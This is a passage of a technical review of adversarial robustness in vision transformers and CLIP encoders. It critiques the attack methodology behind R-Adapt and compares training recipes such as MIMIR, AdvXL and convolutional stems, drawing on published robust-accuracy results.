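Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, applied both methods to ordinary CLIP and the robust models TeCoA and FARE. Measured by CKA, the first block of the robust models did not resemble any block of ordinary CLIP. The early blocks of ordinary CLIP resembled roughly the third to sixth blocks of the robust models. Nie and colleagues infer that fine-tuning changes the function of the first block and moves the usual detection of edges and textures to later blocks.

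Before any swaps, ordinary CLIP had a robust accuracy of 0% at 4/255 on Caltech256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. Replacing its patch embedding with FARE's raised this to 55.0%, and also replacing the first block's attention layer raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining layers added little. The pattern was the same with TeCoA's modules and on four other datasets. Clean accuracy fell as the first modules were replaced, then levelled off. On datasets unlike ImageNet, such as photographs of flowers, replacing the deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy, which Nie and colleagues attribute to overfitting to ImageNet.

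The patch embedding, one of the two early modules, multiplies each patch by a set of learned patterns. A Fourier transform, which splits each pattern into coarse and fine waves, shows that FARE's patterns have stronger coarse waves than CLIP's and equal or weaker fine ones. FARE's embedding therefore acts as a low-pass filter on the pixels, removing some of the fine detail before it produces any tokens.

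The change in the first attention layer was larger. For two random photographs, the layer's outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 in ordinary CLIP, 0.98 in TeCoA and 0.985 in FARE. In FARE, even a plain white image produced nearly the same output as a photograph (0.95). The layer's output in the robust models therefore hardly depends on what is in the picture. If each output is one constant vector plus a part that is unrelated from image to image, a similarity of 0.985 means the varying part is still about 12% as long as the constant one.

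FARE's CLS token attends in this layer mostly to bright, empty areas. Nie and colleagues suggest that small perturbations have little relative effect on nearly white areas. This is doubtful because the patch embedding is linear, so a given pixel change adds the same vector to a white patch as to a dark one. White pixels restrict the attacker only because they can't be made brighter. A simpler explanation is that a layer with a nearly constant output passes on little of its input, whether that is ordinary detail or an attack.

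### A remedy that imitates the early layers

If two early modules provide most of the robustness, it should be possible to imitate them and leave the rest of CLIP unchanged. R-Adapt, by Nie and colleagues, attempts this by freezing all weights and making two changes.

The first change is a blur that multiplies each wave in the image by $\exp(-D^2/2D_0^2)$, where $D$ is the wave's frequency in cycles across the image and $D_0$ is usually 40. In an image 224 pixels wide, a wave with 10 cycles keeps 97% of its strength, one with 80 cycles keeps 14%, and the finest horizontal or vertical wave keeps 2%.

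The other change is a fixed "anchor" $A$ in the first attention layer. If $h$ is the layer's normal output, the model now uses

$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h$$

Nie and colleagues obtain the anchor in three ways:

- They record the first attention layer's output in ordinary CLIP for a plain white image. This needs no training and uses $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = -0.8$.
- They record the same output in a robust model such as FARE, with $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0$. The layer's output is then the same for every image.
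- They start from CLIP's white-image output and optimise the anchor for ten epochs on 2,000 attacked ImageNet images, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. They call this version R-Adapt⁺.

R-Adapt⁺ had the best results. Its clean accuracy over 16 datasets was 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for ordinary CLIP and 56.2% for FARE. Its reported robust accuracy at 4/255 over the same datasets was 57.2%, compared with 52.8% for FARE. FARE was trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet images, 640 times as many as R-Adapt⁺ used. On Caltech256, robust accuracy was 57.5% with the blur alone, 44.2% with the anchor alone and 82.5% with both. Nie and colleagues put R-Adapt⁺ into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and attacked it at 16/255. With an anchor optimised at the same budget, the share of captions that named the right object rose from 21.3% to 85.3%.

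A training-free blur and a constant vector would then be about as good as full adversarial training, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. No other defence in this field has achieved that under a direct attack, so the attack is worth examining closely.

### Which model the attacks were aimed at

The table gives averages over the 16 datasets. APGD-CE is the first of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

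| Model | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | APGD-CE, 1/255 | APGD-CE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.7% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, white-image anchor | 66.2% | 56.4% | 39.2% | 58.8% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt⁺ | 67.0% | 61.3% | 53.5% | 63.1% | 57.2% |

The robust accuracies that Nie and colleagues report under the name AutoAttack are identical to those in the last column, so they come from APGD-CE alone. Plain PGD lowered the accuracy of R-Adapt⁺ by 3.7 points more than APGD-CE did, and that of the white-image version by 9.2 points more, although APGD-CE is supposed to be the stronger attack. If we score each model by the lower of its two accuracies at 4/255, R-Adapt⁺ leads FARE by 0.7 points instead of 4.4, and the white-image version falls nine points behind TeCoA.

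Quadrupling the attack budget lowers the accuracy of TeCoA and FARE by less than two points, which is one of the usual signs of a failed attack. The models themselves can't be the reason, because FARE lost nearly half of its accuracy at 4/255 in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, compared with 6% in the results of Nie and colleagues. The collections of datasets differ, but eleven of the thirteen appear in both, and FARE was trained the same way in both papers. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also retrained FARE at 4/255 and directly attacked LLaVA equipped with it. The average caption score fell from 87.6 to 55.0 at 4/255 and to 39.0 at 8/255, and a stronger series of attacks at 8/255 lowered it to 13.0. Captioning is a different task, but here too the robust encoder clearly performs worse under attack.

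The most likely explanation is that Nie and colleagues computed the attacked images once, on ordinary CLIP, and then showed the same images to every other model. Such transferred attacks barely affect robust encoders, as Schlarmann and colleagues found in a deliberate test. They optimised images at 4/255 against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, which reduced that model's caption score to 3.1. LLaVA with FARE scored 105.3 on the same images, about what it scores on clean ones, but 40.9 when attacked directly.

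The results under FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, fit this explanation. FARE had exactly the same accuracy at 2/255 and 4/255 (54.8%), and so did R-Adapt⁺ (62.4%). If FAB had searched on FARE itself, some images should have needed a perturbation larger than 2/255 but within 4/255, because FARE's accuracy fell by more than 13 points between those budgets in its own paper. If FAB searched on ordinary CLIP, where 2/255 is nearly always enough, it would produce the same images at both budgets, so each model's accuracy would not change.

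The white-image anchor is even harder to reconcile with a direct attack. With $\beta = -0.8$, the first attention layer doesn't ignore a perturbation. It passes on 80% of any change in its output with the opposite sign:

$$\Delta\hat h = -0.8\,\Delta h$$

An attack computed on the altered model uses a gradient that accounts for the sign, but an attack made for the original model now pushes this layer's output the wrong way. The reported 48.4% is therefore easy to explain if the attack was transferred, but the stated mechanism, a layer insensitive to its input, can't explain it.

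When Nie and colleagues optimised the R-Adapt⁺ anchor for 20 iterations instead of 10, robust accuracy on Caltech256 rose to 89.5%, which is oddly higher than the 88.1% that ordinary CLIP reaches on unaltered images. They don't report this version's clean accuracy, which may have been higher still. But a network trained on a small set of attacked images can also learn to recognise the typical traces of that attack and use them to find the right label. For another model, Qwen3-VL, they describe generating the 2,000 attacked images before optimisation starts, whereas adversarial training generates new ones as the model changes.

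None of this is proof, because Nie and colleagues don't state which model they computed the classification attacks on, and the project page for *What Makes VLMs Robust?* doesn't identify it either. In March 2026 the *R-Adapt* repository contained only an announcement that the code was coming soon. The attacks might instead have been run on each model separately and failed for some other reason. In either case, the figures are loose upper bounds.

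The problem may be wider than one paper. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports an attack that reduced ordinary CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.2% but FARE's only from 42.4% to 40.0%. On CIFAR-100, TeCoA's accuracy rose from 34.8% on clean images to 34.9% on attacked ones, which should not happen if the attack was aimed at TeCoA. When robust accuracy at 4/255 is almost equal to clean accuracy, readers should check where the attacked images came from before comparing the figure with other results.

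### What remains if the attacks were transferred

The measurements that involve no attack are still valid. The first block of TeCoA and FARE differs from ordinary CLIP's more than the other blocks do, FARE's patch embedding favours coarse patterns, and the first attention layer of both models hardly depends on the image. These are real effects of adversarial fine-tuning, but they may be less universal than Nie and colleagues think, because TeCoA and FARE started from the same model and were trained on the same photographs. The accuracies on clean images are also still valid, as is the finding that fine-tuning the deeper layers lowers accuracy on unfamiliar datasets.

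The robust accuracy of 55.0% after the first swap does not establish that robustness is in the early layers, because the attack images were made for the original CLIP. These images often fail once the patch embedding is replaced, but that may be because the new embedding is robust or merely because it is different. One control would be to swap in the patch embedding from a copy of CLIP fine-tuned to a similar extent on clean photographs. If the same images often failed against that hybrid too, the original result would be weak evidence of robustness.

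Nie and colleagues also ranked the heads of the first attention layer by how much each contributes to accuracy on attacked images. They found that the most helpful heads attend to white areas, and they call this causal evidence. If the images came from an attack on another model, the evidence applies only to transferred attacks.

The order of the swaps also affects the results, even with a perfect attack. Nie and colleagues always began at the input, so they credited early modules with any robustness that later ones could have provided equally well. If the robust patch embedding and the robust later blocks could each stop most attacks alone, the embedding would look decisive when swapping from the front, and the last blocks would look decisive when swapping from the back. A better experiment would swap in both directions and put ordinary modules into the robust model to see which one makes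 it vulnerable. It would compute new attacks through the hybrid after every swap. With 24 blocks of two layers each, this takes about fifty evaluations per direction, which is feasible on a thousand images.

R-Adapt may still be useful against an attacker who has only the public CLIP and doesn't know about the changes, and it keeps far more clean accuracy than FARE. There is little reason to expect it to help much against an attacker who knows the defence. The blur is linear, so the attacker can differentiate through it exactly, and a low-frequency perturbation passes through almost unchanged. The anchor blocks at most one route, because the perturbation also stays in the residual stream, where every later attention layer can pick it up.

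Malik and colleagues provide firmer evidence that the later parts of a model can't easily make up for a fragile early stage. They trained LLaVA adversarially with its image network frozen. When that network was ordinary CLIP, the average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under their strongest attack was zero. When they started with a robust image network, the same procedure raised the score under that attack from 41.6 to 43.5. When they let the robust image network train too, the score dropped to 35.1. These attacks targeted the complete model, so the experiment doesn't show which layers of the image network matter.

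### Attention maps and features after fine-tuning

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, plotted the attention of the CLS token in the last block of DeiT-S. After ordinary training, the maps of the six heads were mostly sparse and looked alike. After adversarial training at 4/255, the heads concentrated on the object, each on a different part. So a robust ViT can have a first attention layer that ignores the image and a last one with clearer maps than after ordinary training, although the two observations come from different models. The maps are also only a few selected examples.

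Croce and Hein also placed a small sticker at every position in the image and recorded how far an attacker could raise the loss there. The positions that raised it most had no obvious relation to the picture for ordinary models, but for adversarially trained models they lay on parts of the object that are typical of its class. To fool a robust model, an attacker apparently has to alter parts of the image that a person would also look at.

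*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, the MIT study by Gao and colleagues, fine-tuned ViT-B/16 models on blur or random noise, with 10,000 photographs for each, and not on optimised attacks. Its finding that the model's features hardly changed therefore need not contradict the results above. Accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Training on blur didn't help with noise, and training on noise didn't help with blur. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same, whereas adversarial fine-tuning lowered FARE's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by twelve points.

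Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on the second-to-last block of the ordinary model and of the fine-tuned ones. For each model, they measured how similar the SAE's activations were for a photograph and its damaged version. The distributions of these similarities were nearly identical before and after fine-tuning. The features themselves may still have changed, since two models could use quite different features and react to blur by the same amount. The study also covers only one block near the output, while the largest changes in TeCoA and FARE were at the input. It does show that a model can get better at handling damaged images without any visible change in its late features. It doesn't show whether training on real attacks changes those features, as it did in the convolutional networks of Gorton and Lewis.

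### Choosing layers by how easily they overfit

Instead of asking where robustness ends up, one can ask which layers should go on learning. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, presented at the ICCV 2025 conference, start from the problem that adversarial training tends to overfit in ViTs. The model becomes robust on its training images, and the gain doesn't carry over to new ones. As a warning sign they use sharpness, the largest increase in the loss that a small change to a layer's weights $w_i$ can cause:

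$$\gamma_i = \sum_x \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L_{\text{adv}}(w_i + \epsilon, x) - L_{\text{adv}}(w_i, x) \;\propto\; \sum_x \left\|\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}(w_i,x)}{\partial w_i}\right\|_2 \;\text{(approximately)}$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on attacked images and $\rho$ limits the size of the change. The approximation on the right needs a single backward pass for all layers. SAFER begins with ordinary adversarial training of the whole model, then freezes everything except the sharpest layers, about 5% of the total. It trains these with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for finding weights where the loss is low and stays low at nearby weights. Every ten epochs it remeasures sharpness and updates the selection. An epoch takes about 3% longer than in ordinary adversarial training.

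Gopal and colleagues compared this with SAM on all layers and with SAFER on randomly chosen layers. The results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, a little under 8/255, were:

| Model and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, all layers with SAM | 77.1% | 54.5% | 45.1% |
| DeiT-Ti, random layers | 79.2% | 65.5% | 45.4% |
| DeiT-Ti, sharpest layers | 82.4% | 68.5% | 50.1% |
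| ViT-S, all layers with SAM | 80.1% | 52.1% | 48.1% |
| ViT-S, random layers | 80.2% | 64.4% | 46.2% |
| ViT-S, sharpest layers | 83.4% | 68.9% | 50.1% |

The PGD column exaggerates the benefit. Training randomly chosen layers produces most of the gain under PGD, but that gain disappears under AutoAttack, so training only a few layers seems mainly to make the models harder to attack with PGD. Under AutoAttack, training the sharpest layers beats training random ones by about four to five points, and beats training all layers by five points in DeiT-Ti and two in ViT-S. The choice of layers therefore matters, but by much less than the gains of up to 20 points that the paper reports.

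The sharpest layers of DeiT-Ti were numbers 8, 10, 11, 13 and 16. DeiT-Ti has only twelve blocks, so the count must include the separate weight matrices inside each block. With four matrices per block, these layers would lie somewhere between the second and fifth blocks, early in the network but not at the very start. The supplement to *SAFER* reports that the selected layers differ between models but hardly depend on the dataset. Gopal and colleagues don't know why these layers overfit. A layer that overfits easily isn't necessarily the one an attack exploits, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the claim that robustness begins in the patch embedding. It does suggest a check that takes little compute for anyone who fine-tunes a ViT on attacks, provided that they test the outcome with AutoAttack and not PGD alone.

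## Choosing a backbone and training it on attacks

An architectural change meant to make a ViT robust has to beat an ordinary ViT trained adversarially, which is a demanding baseline. *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.05% accuracy under PGD for a ViT-S trained only on clean ImageNet images. The same architecture trained on attacks reached 46.1% accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack, the stronger test. The training recipe can also change robust accuracy by more than ten points, more than most architectural changes do, so a comparison of two architectures is informative only if both were trained with the same recipe.

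### The recipe, step by step

Early attempts to train ViTs on attacks often failed. Bai and colleagues found that training collapsed when they used heavy data augmentation from the start, so they increased it gradually. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), Mo, Wu and colleagues concluded that a ViT needs pre-training and the SGD optimiser. SGD updates weights in a simpler way than the adaptive optimisers normally used for transformers. They also made ViTs more robust by randomly blocking the gradients from some attention blocks during training, or removing the perturbation from some patches.

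Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compare their own recipe with one by Debenedetti and colleagues from about the same time. Together with later work, the two recipes give five steps:

1. Start from a model that already classifies clean ImageNet images well, and train all its weights on attacks. Singh and colleagues gained nothing more by starting from a model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection.
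2. Match the augmentation to the length of training. Debenedetti and colleagues used only random crops, flips and colour changes. Singh and colleagues could add heavy augmentation, such as blending two images or erasing random areas, because they started from a trained model.
3. Warm up. Debenedetti and colleagues raised ε gradually to its final value, so the network met weak attacks first. Singh and colleagues instead used a warm-up of the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.
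4. Attack each batch with one to three gradient steps. One step is risky because the network may learn to resist only that attack. One ViT-S that Xu and colleagues trained with one-step attacks kept 19.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 36.9% with two steps, although its clean accuracy (68.2%) gave little warning.
5. Train for up to 300 epochs while lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve.

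SGD has turned out to be unnecessary for adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses a ViT-B/16 trained against three-step PGD attacks for 300 epochs with the adaptive optimiser AdamW.

Singh and colleagues added the steps one at a time to a ViT-S, with two attack steps throughout. They did the same for a version with a convolutional stem, which replaces the single step from patches to tokens with a few small convolution layers. Robust accuracy is for a budget of 4/255:

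| Training | Patch embedding, clean | Patch embedding, robust | Convolutional stem, clean | Convolutional stem, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 61.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 34.4% |
| The same, from a clean-trained model | 66.8% | 39.1% | 71.2% | 44.3% |
| The same, with heavy augmentation | 65.2% | 39.2% | 69.9% | 44.0% |
| The same, for 300 epochs | 69.2% | 44.0% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

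Starting from weights trained on clean images helped most. Heavy augmentation did not improve robust accuracy in 50 epochs and lowered clean accuracy, so someone with little computing time should probably leave it out. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where light augmentation was best in normal training and heavy augmentation helped when they trained for 800 epochs.

Training for 300 epochs with two attack steps takes about as much compute as 900 ordinary epochs. Xu and colleagues estimate that training a ViT-B for 300 epochs on four A6000 graphics cards takes 113 hours with a fast one-step method and 451 hours with ten-step PGD. If the time grows linearly with the number of steps, two steps would take about 150 hours. Extra steps improve robustness only slightly. Singh and colleagues measured 46.4% robust accuracy with one step and 47.5% with two for a ConvNeXt-T (a modern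 convolutional network) with a convolutional stem. In longer training, a third step added 0.7 points.

The loss can also be changed. TRADES, a common alternative to the loss of Mądry and colleagues, trains the network to label the clean image correctly and to give the attacked image $x'$ similar class probabilities:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L(f(x), y) + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how much that difference counts. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the 2025 comparison of pre-trained backbones, found TRADES better overall, especially for the larger models. Its experiments used small datasets and models with 5 to 90 million weights. Starting from a backbone already trained on attacks was clearly the best choice when there was only enough computation to train the last layer, or to train the whole network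 for five epochs.

### Training on a billion images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvXL, which reduces the computation for adversarial training enough to make it practical for very large models. AdvXL first trains for a long time on images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels and attacked with one gradient step. At this size, a ViT-B/16 processes 49 patches instead of 196. AdvXL then trains briefly at 224 × 224 pixels with three-step attacks. A ViT-B/16 had 39.3% accuracy under PGD after the first stage, and 20 epochs of the second stage raised this to 52.5%. Training at full resolution throughout reached 54.5%, but its first stage took four times as much computation.

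AdvXL uses the compute it saves to train larger models on more data. Images from the web have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses CLIP's text network, with its weights frozen, to turn each caption into a vector. The image network then learns to match each attacked image to its own caption.

Increasing model size alone helped little. On ImageNet, a ViT-L had 54.7% accuracy under PGD, and the larger ViT-H had 54.9% using more than three times the computation. When Wang and colleagues added ImageNet-21k without training longer, the ViT-L improved by 1.4 points. Their largest model, ViT-g/14, has about a billion weights and was trained on about 1.3 billion captioned images. It used roughly twelve times as much computation as the best earlier model.

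### Pre-training on masked and attacked images

Xu and colleagues looked for a better starting point than a clean-trained classifier. Their method, MIMIR, adapts masked autoencoding, in which a network learns to reconstruct the hidden parts of an image. It works as follows:

1. Hide 75% of the patches at random.
2. Alter the visible patches with a one-step attack that makes the reconstruction worse.
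3. Pass the altered patches through the ViT, and let a small second network, the decoder, reconstruct the clean image from the resulting tokens.
4. Update both networks to reduce the reconstruction error and a penalty.
5. After 800 epochs, discard the decoder, add a classification head and train the model adversarially in the usual way.

With $z$ for the ViT's output and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction, the objective is

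$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\hat{x}(x+\delta) - x\|^2 + \lambda\, I(x+\delta,\, z)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much information $z$ contains about the attacked image. Together, the penalty on this information and the reconstruction error train the network to keep what belongs to the clean image and, ideally, discard only the perturbation.

Xu and colleagues support this with a bound. Let $F$ be an ordinary classifier with $k$ classes, and $p_e$ the probability that $F$ gives the attacked image and its reconstruction different labels. Then

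$$I(x+\delta, z) \ge H(F(x+\delta)) - H_b(p_e) - p_e \log_2(k-1)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the labels and $H_b$ that of a yes-or-no event with probability $p_e$. With ten equally common labels, the right side is 3.3 bits if the two labels always agree and zero if they differ 90% of the time, as unrelated labels would. A small $I$ therefore forces the reconstruction to lose the label that the attack produced. It doesn't force the reconstruction to have the correct label, because a network that discards everything also has a small $I$.

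They also argue that minimising $I(x+\delta,z)$ removes only the perturbation, because $I(x+\delta,z) = I(x,z) + I(\delta,z)$ if $x$ and $\delta$ are independent. But an attacker computes $\delta$ from $x$, so the two are not independent. The equation can also fail for independent variables. If $x$ and $\delta$ are two fair coin flips, counted as 0 or 1, and $z$ is their sum, the left side is 1.5 bits and the right side is 1 bit.

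The experiments show how much each part contributes. All the models in this table are ViT-S on ImageNet, tested with AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Start | Adversarial training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | One step, 100 epochs | 66.0% | 31.4% |
| Clean-trained classifier | One step, 100 epochs | 67.0% | 33.7% |
| Masked autoencoder, no attacks | One step, 100 epochs | 70.0% | 35.6% |
| MIMIR | One step, 100 epochs | 71.0% | 37.2% |
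| MIMIR | Two steps, 100 epochs | 70.8% | 38.2% |
| MIMIR | Two steps of APGD, 100 epochs | 68.8% | 42.9% |
| MIMIR | Two steps of APGD, 300 epochs | 71.0% | 46.1% |

APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD. Attacking the images during pre-training added 1.6 points over ordinary masked pre-training, while the stronger attack and longer schedule afterwards added almost nine. The penalty itself seems to add about a point. Without it, the model reached 36.9% with two steps, compared with 38.2% for full MIMIR.

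For ViT-B, Xu and colleagues report a four-point gain over Singh and colleagues' recipe, from 50.3% to 54.3%. But their comparison omits an earlier ViT-B, listed by both Singh and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, that reached 53.5% with slightly higher clean accuracy. Against that model, the gain is 0.8 points. The pre-training also took an estimated 113 hours on four graphics cards, before any adversarial training of the classifier.

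MIMIR produces a standard ViT with nothing in it that could hide gradients, so its AutoAttack results are about as reliable as those of any adversarially trained network. The paper's two adaptive attacks add little further evidence. One, which raises the mutual information, is barely stronger than PGD, and the other, which attacks the ViT's output vectors, is much weaker. The ImageNet figures for these attacks may also come from a smaller perturbation budget than the stated 4/255, because a ViT-S with the same training keeps 54.6% accuracy under PGD in these tests but 42.4% elsewhere in the paper.

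### The best results and their price

The ViT-g/14 of Wang and colleagues appears to have the highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, at 71.0%, and it labels 83.9% of clean images correctly. The table compares it with smaller models, all tested with AutoAttack. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows.

| Model | Weights | Training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
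| ViT-S, MIMIR | 22 million | ImageNet | 71.0% | 46.1% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 23 million | ImageNet | 72.6% | 48.1% |
| ViT-B, MIMIR | 87 million | ImageNet | 76.3% | 54.3% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem, MIMIR | 87 million | ImageNet | 76.3% | 55.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues | 89 million | ImageNet | 75.2% | 56.3% |
| Swin-L, MIMIR | 197 million | ImageNet | 78.6% | 59.7% |
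| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 1,013 million | ImageNet and 1.3 billion from the web | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Xu and colleagues also trained their pre-trained models on clean images only. The ViT-B then reached 83.2% clean accuracy, 6.9 points more than with adversarial training, and the ViT-S reached 78.7%, 7.7 points more. These gaps may understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the clean versions had a shorter schedule and only light augmentation. The loss for the ViT-g/14 is unknown, because Wang and colleagues compare it only with other robust models. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of the clean-trained ViT-B, but it was trained on a billion images, compared with 1.3 million for the ViT-B.

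Testing a model at a higher resolution than it was trained on can improve its accuracy slightly. Singh and colleagues trained their models at 224 × 224 pixels and tested them at higher resolutions, adjusting the position vectors to the larger number of patches. At 288 × 288, the ViT-S with a convolutional stem gained 1.2 points of accuracy on both clean and attacked images. This is surprising because the attacker can alter 65% more pixel values at that resolution. A ViT-B did best at 256 × 256, with 55.8% robust accuracy.

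Larger perturbation budgets remain much harder to defend against. After 25 more epochs of training at 8/255, the ViT-S with a convolutional stem had 28.2% robust accuracy at that budget and 67.5% clean accuracy.

### Convolutional stems

The convolutional stem for a ViT has four convolution layers, each followed by layer normalisation and GELU. Each convolution halves the width and height of the grid, so together they reduce it from 224×224 to 14×14. The rest of the ViT still receives 196 tokens, and a ViT-S grows by only about 0.7 million weights.

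In the recipe table above, the stem added 2.6 points of robust accuracy when adversarial training started from random weights and about five when it started from a clean-trained model, both in 50 epochs. The 2.6-point gain is the fairer estimate because the clean-trained models with a stem had extra training on clean images. No such models existed, so Singh and colleagues made their own by replacing the patch embedding of a trained ViT and training it on clean images for another 100 epochs.

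The stem helped more against attacks not used in training. Under perturbations of Euclidean length 2, the ViT-S trained for 300 epochs kept 37.5% accuracy without the stem and 50.4% with it. The benefit shrinks in larger models. For a ViT-B trained for 50 epochs, the stem raised accuracy by 2.6 points at 4/255 and 2.2 at Euclidean length 2, but lowered it by 1.9 points when the attacker could change a few values by a large amount.

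MIMIR and the stem seem to provide about the same benefit. MIMIR raised the robust accuracy of the ViT-S with an ordinary patch embedding from 37.5% to 49.1% at Euclidean length 2, almost as much as the stem did. In a ViT-S that already had the stem, MIMIR changed robust accuracy at 4/255 only from 48.1% to 48.4%. This difference is smaller than the standard error of each figure, which is about 0.7 points with 5,000 test images. Someone without the compute for 800 epochs of pre-training would lose little robustness by using the stem instead.

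Singh and colleagues don't know why the stem helps against unfamiliar attacks. One might guess that cutting the image into separate patches is harmful, but experiments on a ResNet-50 by Croce and Hein point the other way. They changed one component at a time and trained each version on one-step attacks for 16 epochs:

| Network | Clean | Robust at 4/255 | Robust at Euclidean length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
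| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| With GELU instead of ReLU | 61.8% | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| With a patch embedding | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| With both | 64.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| With both and depth-wise convolutions | 64.6% | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2% | 37.9% | 29.5% |

Here, replacing a convolution with a patch embedding more than doubled accuracy at Euclidean length 2. The two results are compatible because the convolutional stems differ. ResNet-50 begins with a single large convolution and then keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood, while the newer stem uses several small convolutions with normalisation between them. Knowing only that one input stage uses patches and another uses convolutions is therefore not enough to predict which will be more robust.

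### Activation functions and patch size

In the same experiments, GELU alone added 1.5 points at 4/255 and the patch embedding alone subtracted 0.7, but together they added 5.3. Testing one change at a time would have missed most of this gain. Croce and Hein used 1,000 test images, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. After 100 epochs of training, the version with both changes and depth-wise convolutions, which process each channel separately, kept 44.0% at 4/255, compared with 36.7% for a ResNet-50 with GELU. The modified network was trained on attacks of up to three steps and the ResNet-50 on attacks of two, but one extra step is unlikely to explain a difference of seven points.

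A standard ViT already uses GELU, so this finding is mainly a warning that comparisons with other architectures can mislead when the activation functions differ. Croce and Hein report that Bai and colleagues only had to switch ResNet-50 to GELU for it to match the robustness of DeiT-S after adversarial training.

Patch size also matters, at least for small images. Xu and colleagues trained ViT-S models on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide:

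| Patch width | Tokens from patches | Clean | Robust under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 256 | 88.1% | 56.6% |
| 4 pixels | 64 | 84.4% | 51.1% |
| 8 pixels | 16 | 77.6% | 34.6% |

Smaller patches made the models more accurate in both tests, even though they produce more tokens and the bounds on attention's sensitivity grow with the number of tokens. Part of the gain reflects a better classifier, but the share of correct labels that stayed correct under attack also rose, from 45% with the largest patches to 64% with the smallest. Smaller patches also require more computation, since attention compares every token with every other.

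### Hybrids and convolutional networks

XCiT combines attention between channels, instead of tokens, with convolutions that exchange information between neighbouring patches. Debenedetti and colleagues trained an XCiT, a ViT-S and a ConvNeXt-T for 110 epochs on one-step attacks. Singh and colleagues list their accuracy under attack at 4/255 as 37.9% for the ViT-S, 41.8% for the XCiT and 44.4% for the ConvNeXt-T. XCiT differs from a ViT in both its attention and its convolutions, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two helped. With the recipe of Singh and colleagues, a ViT-S with a convolutional stem but no convolutions in its blocks reached 44.3% after 50 epochs.

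*Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions* (2023) describes two other designs, RVT ("Robust Vision Transformer") and FAN ("fully attentional network"), as state-of-the-art robust architectures, but it also reports that their accuracy drops by more than 15% on images with damage such as random noise. Even good results on such images would not establish resistance to PGD.

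Broader comparisons give conflicting results about which family is best. *Exploring the Relationship Between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a small set of ImageNet-style photographs, and tested them with several kinds of attack. According to the paper's supplement, every model was trained for 100 epochs with the same batch size and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Transformers such as PVT, and the hybrid CoAtNet, often did better than convolutional networks, which tended to resist only particular attacks.

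*A Guide to Robust Generalization* reached the opposite conclusion about convolutional networks. It adapted 40 pre-trained backbones to six small datasets, using two losses and three training protocols, and tested the resulting 1,440 configurations on five kinds of images, from clean to attacked. Convolutional networks pre-trained with labels on large datasets often did best, and hybrids looked promising. The guide tuned the training settings for each configuration, while the 2023 study held many of them fixed. Its backbones also differ in their pre-training. The guide's ranking is more useful for someone adapting a pre-trained model with little data, but it is weaker evidence about attention itself.

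The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues trained ViTs and ConvNeXts with the same two-stage recipe and tested them with PGD:

| Training data | Size | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Base | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet and 400 million captioned images | Large | 62.2% | 58.5% |

The ConvNeXt was ahead when trained on ImageNet alone, and the ViT was ahead with far more data. The models were also larger with more data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of data from that of size. For training on ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem is a sensible default against changes of up to 4/255 per value. If the attacker might use a different kind of perturbation, a ViT with a convolutional stem is the better choice. In tests by Singh and colleagues, the ViT-B version kept 56.3% accuracy against perturbations of Euclidean length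 2, compared with 49.1% for ConvNeXt-B, and was only 1.5 points behind at 4/255.

### Whether convolutions suit a robust ViT

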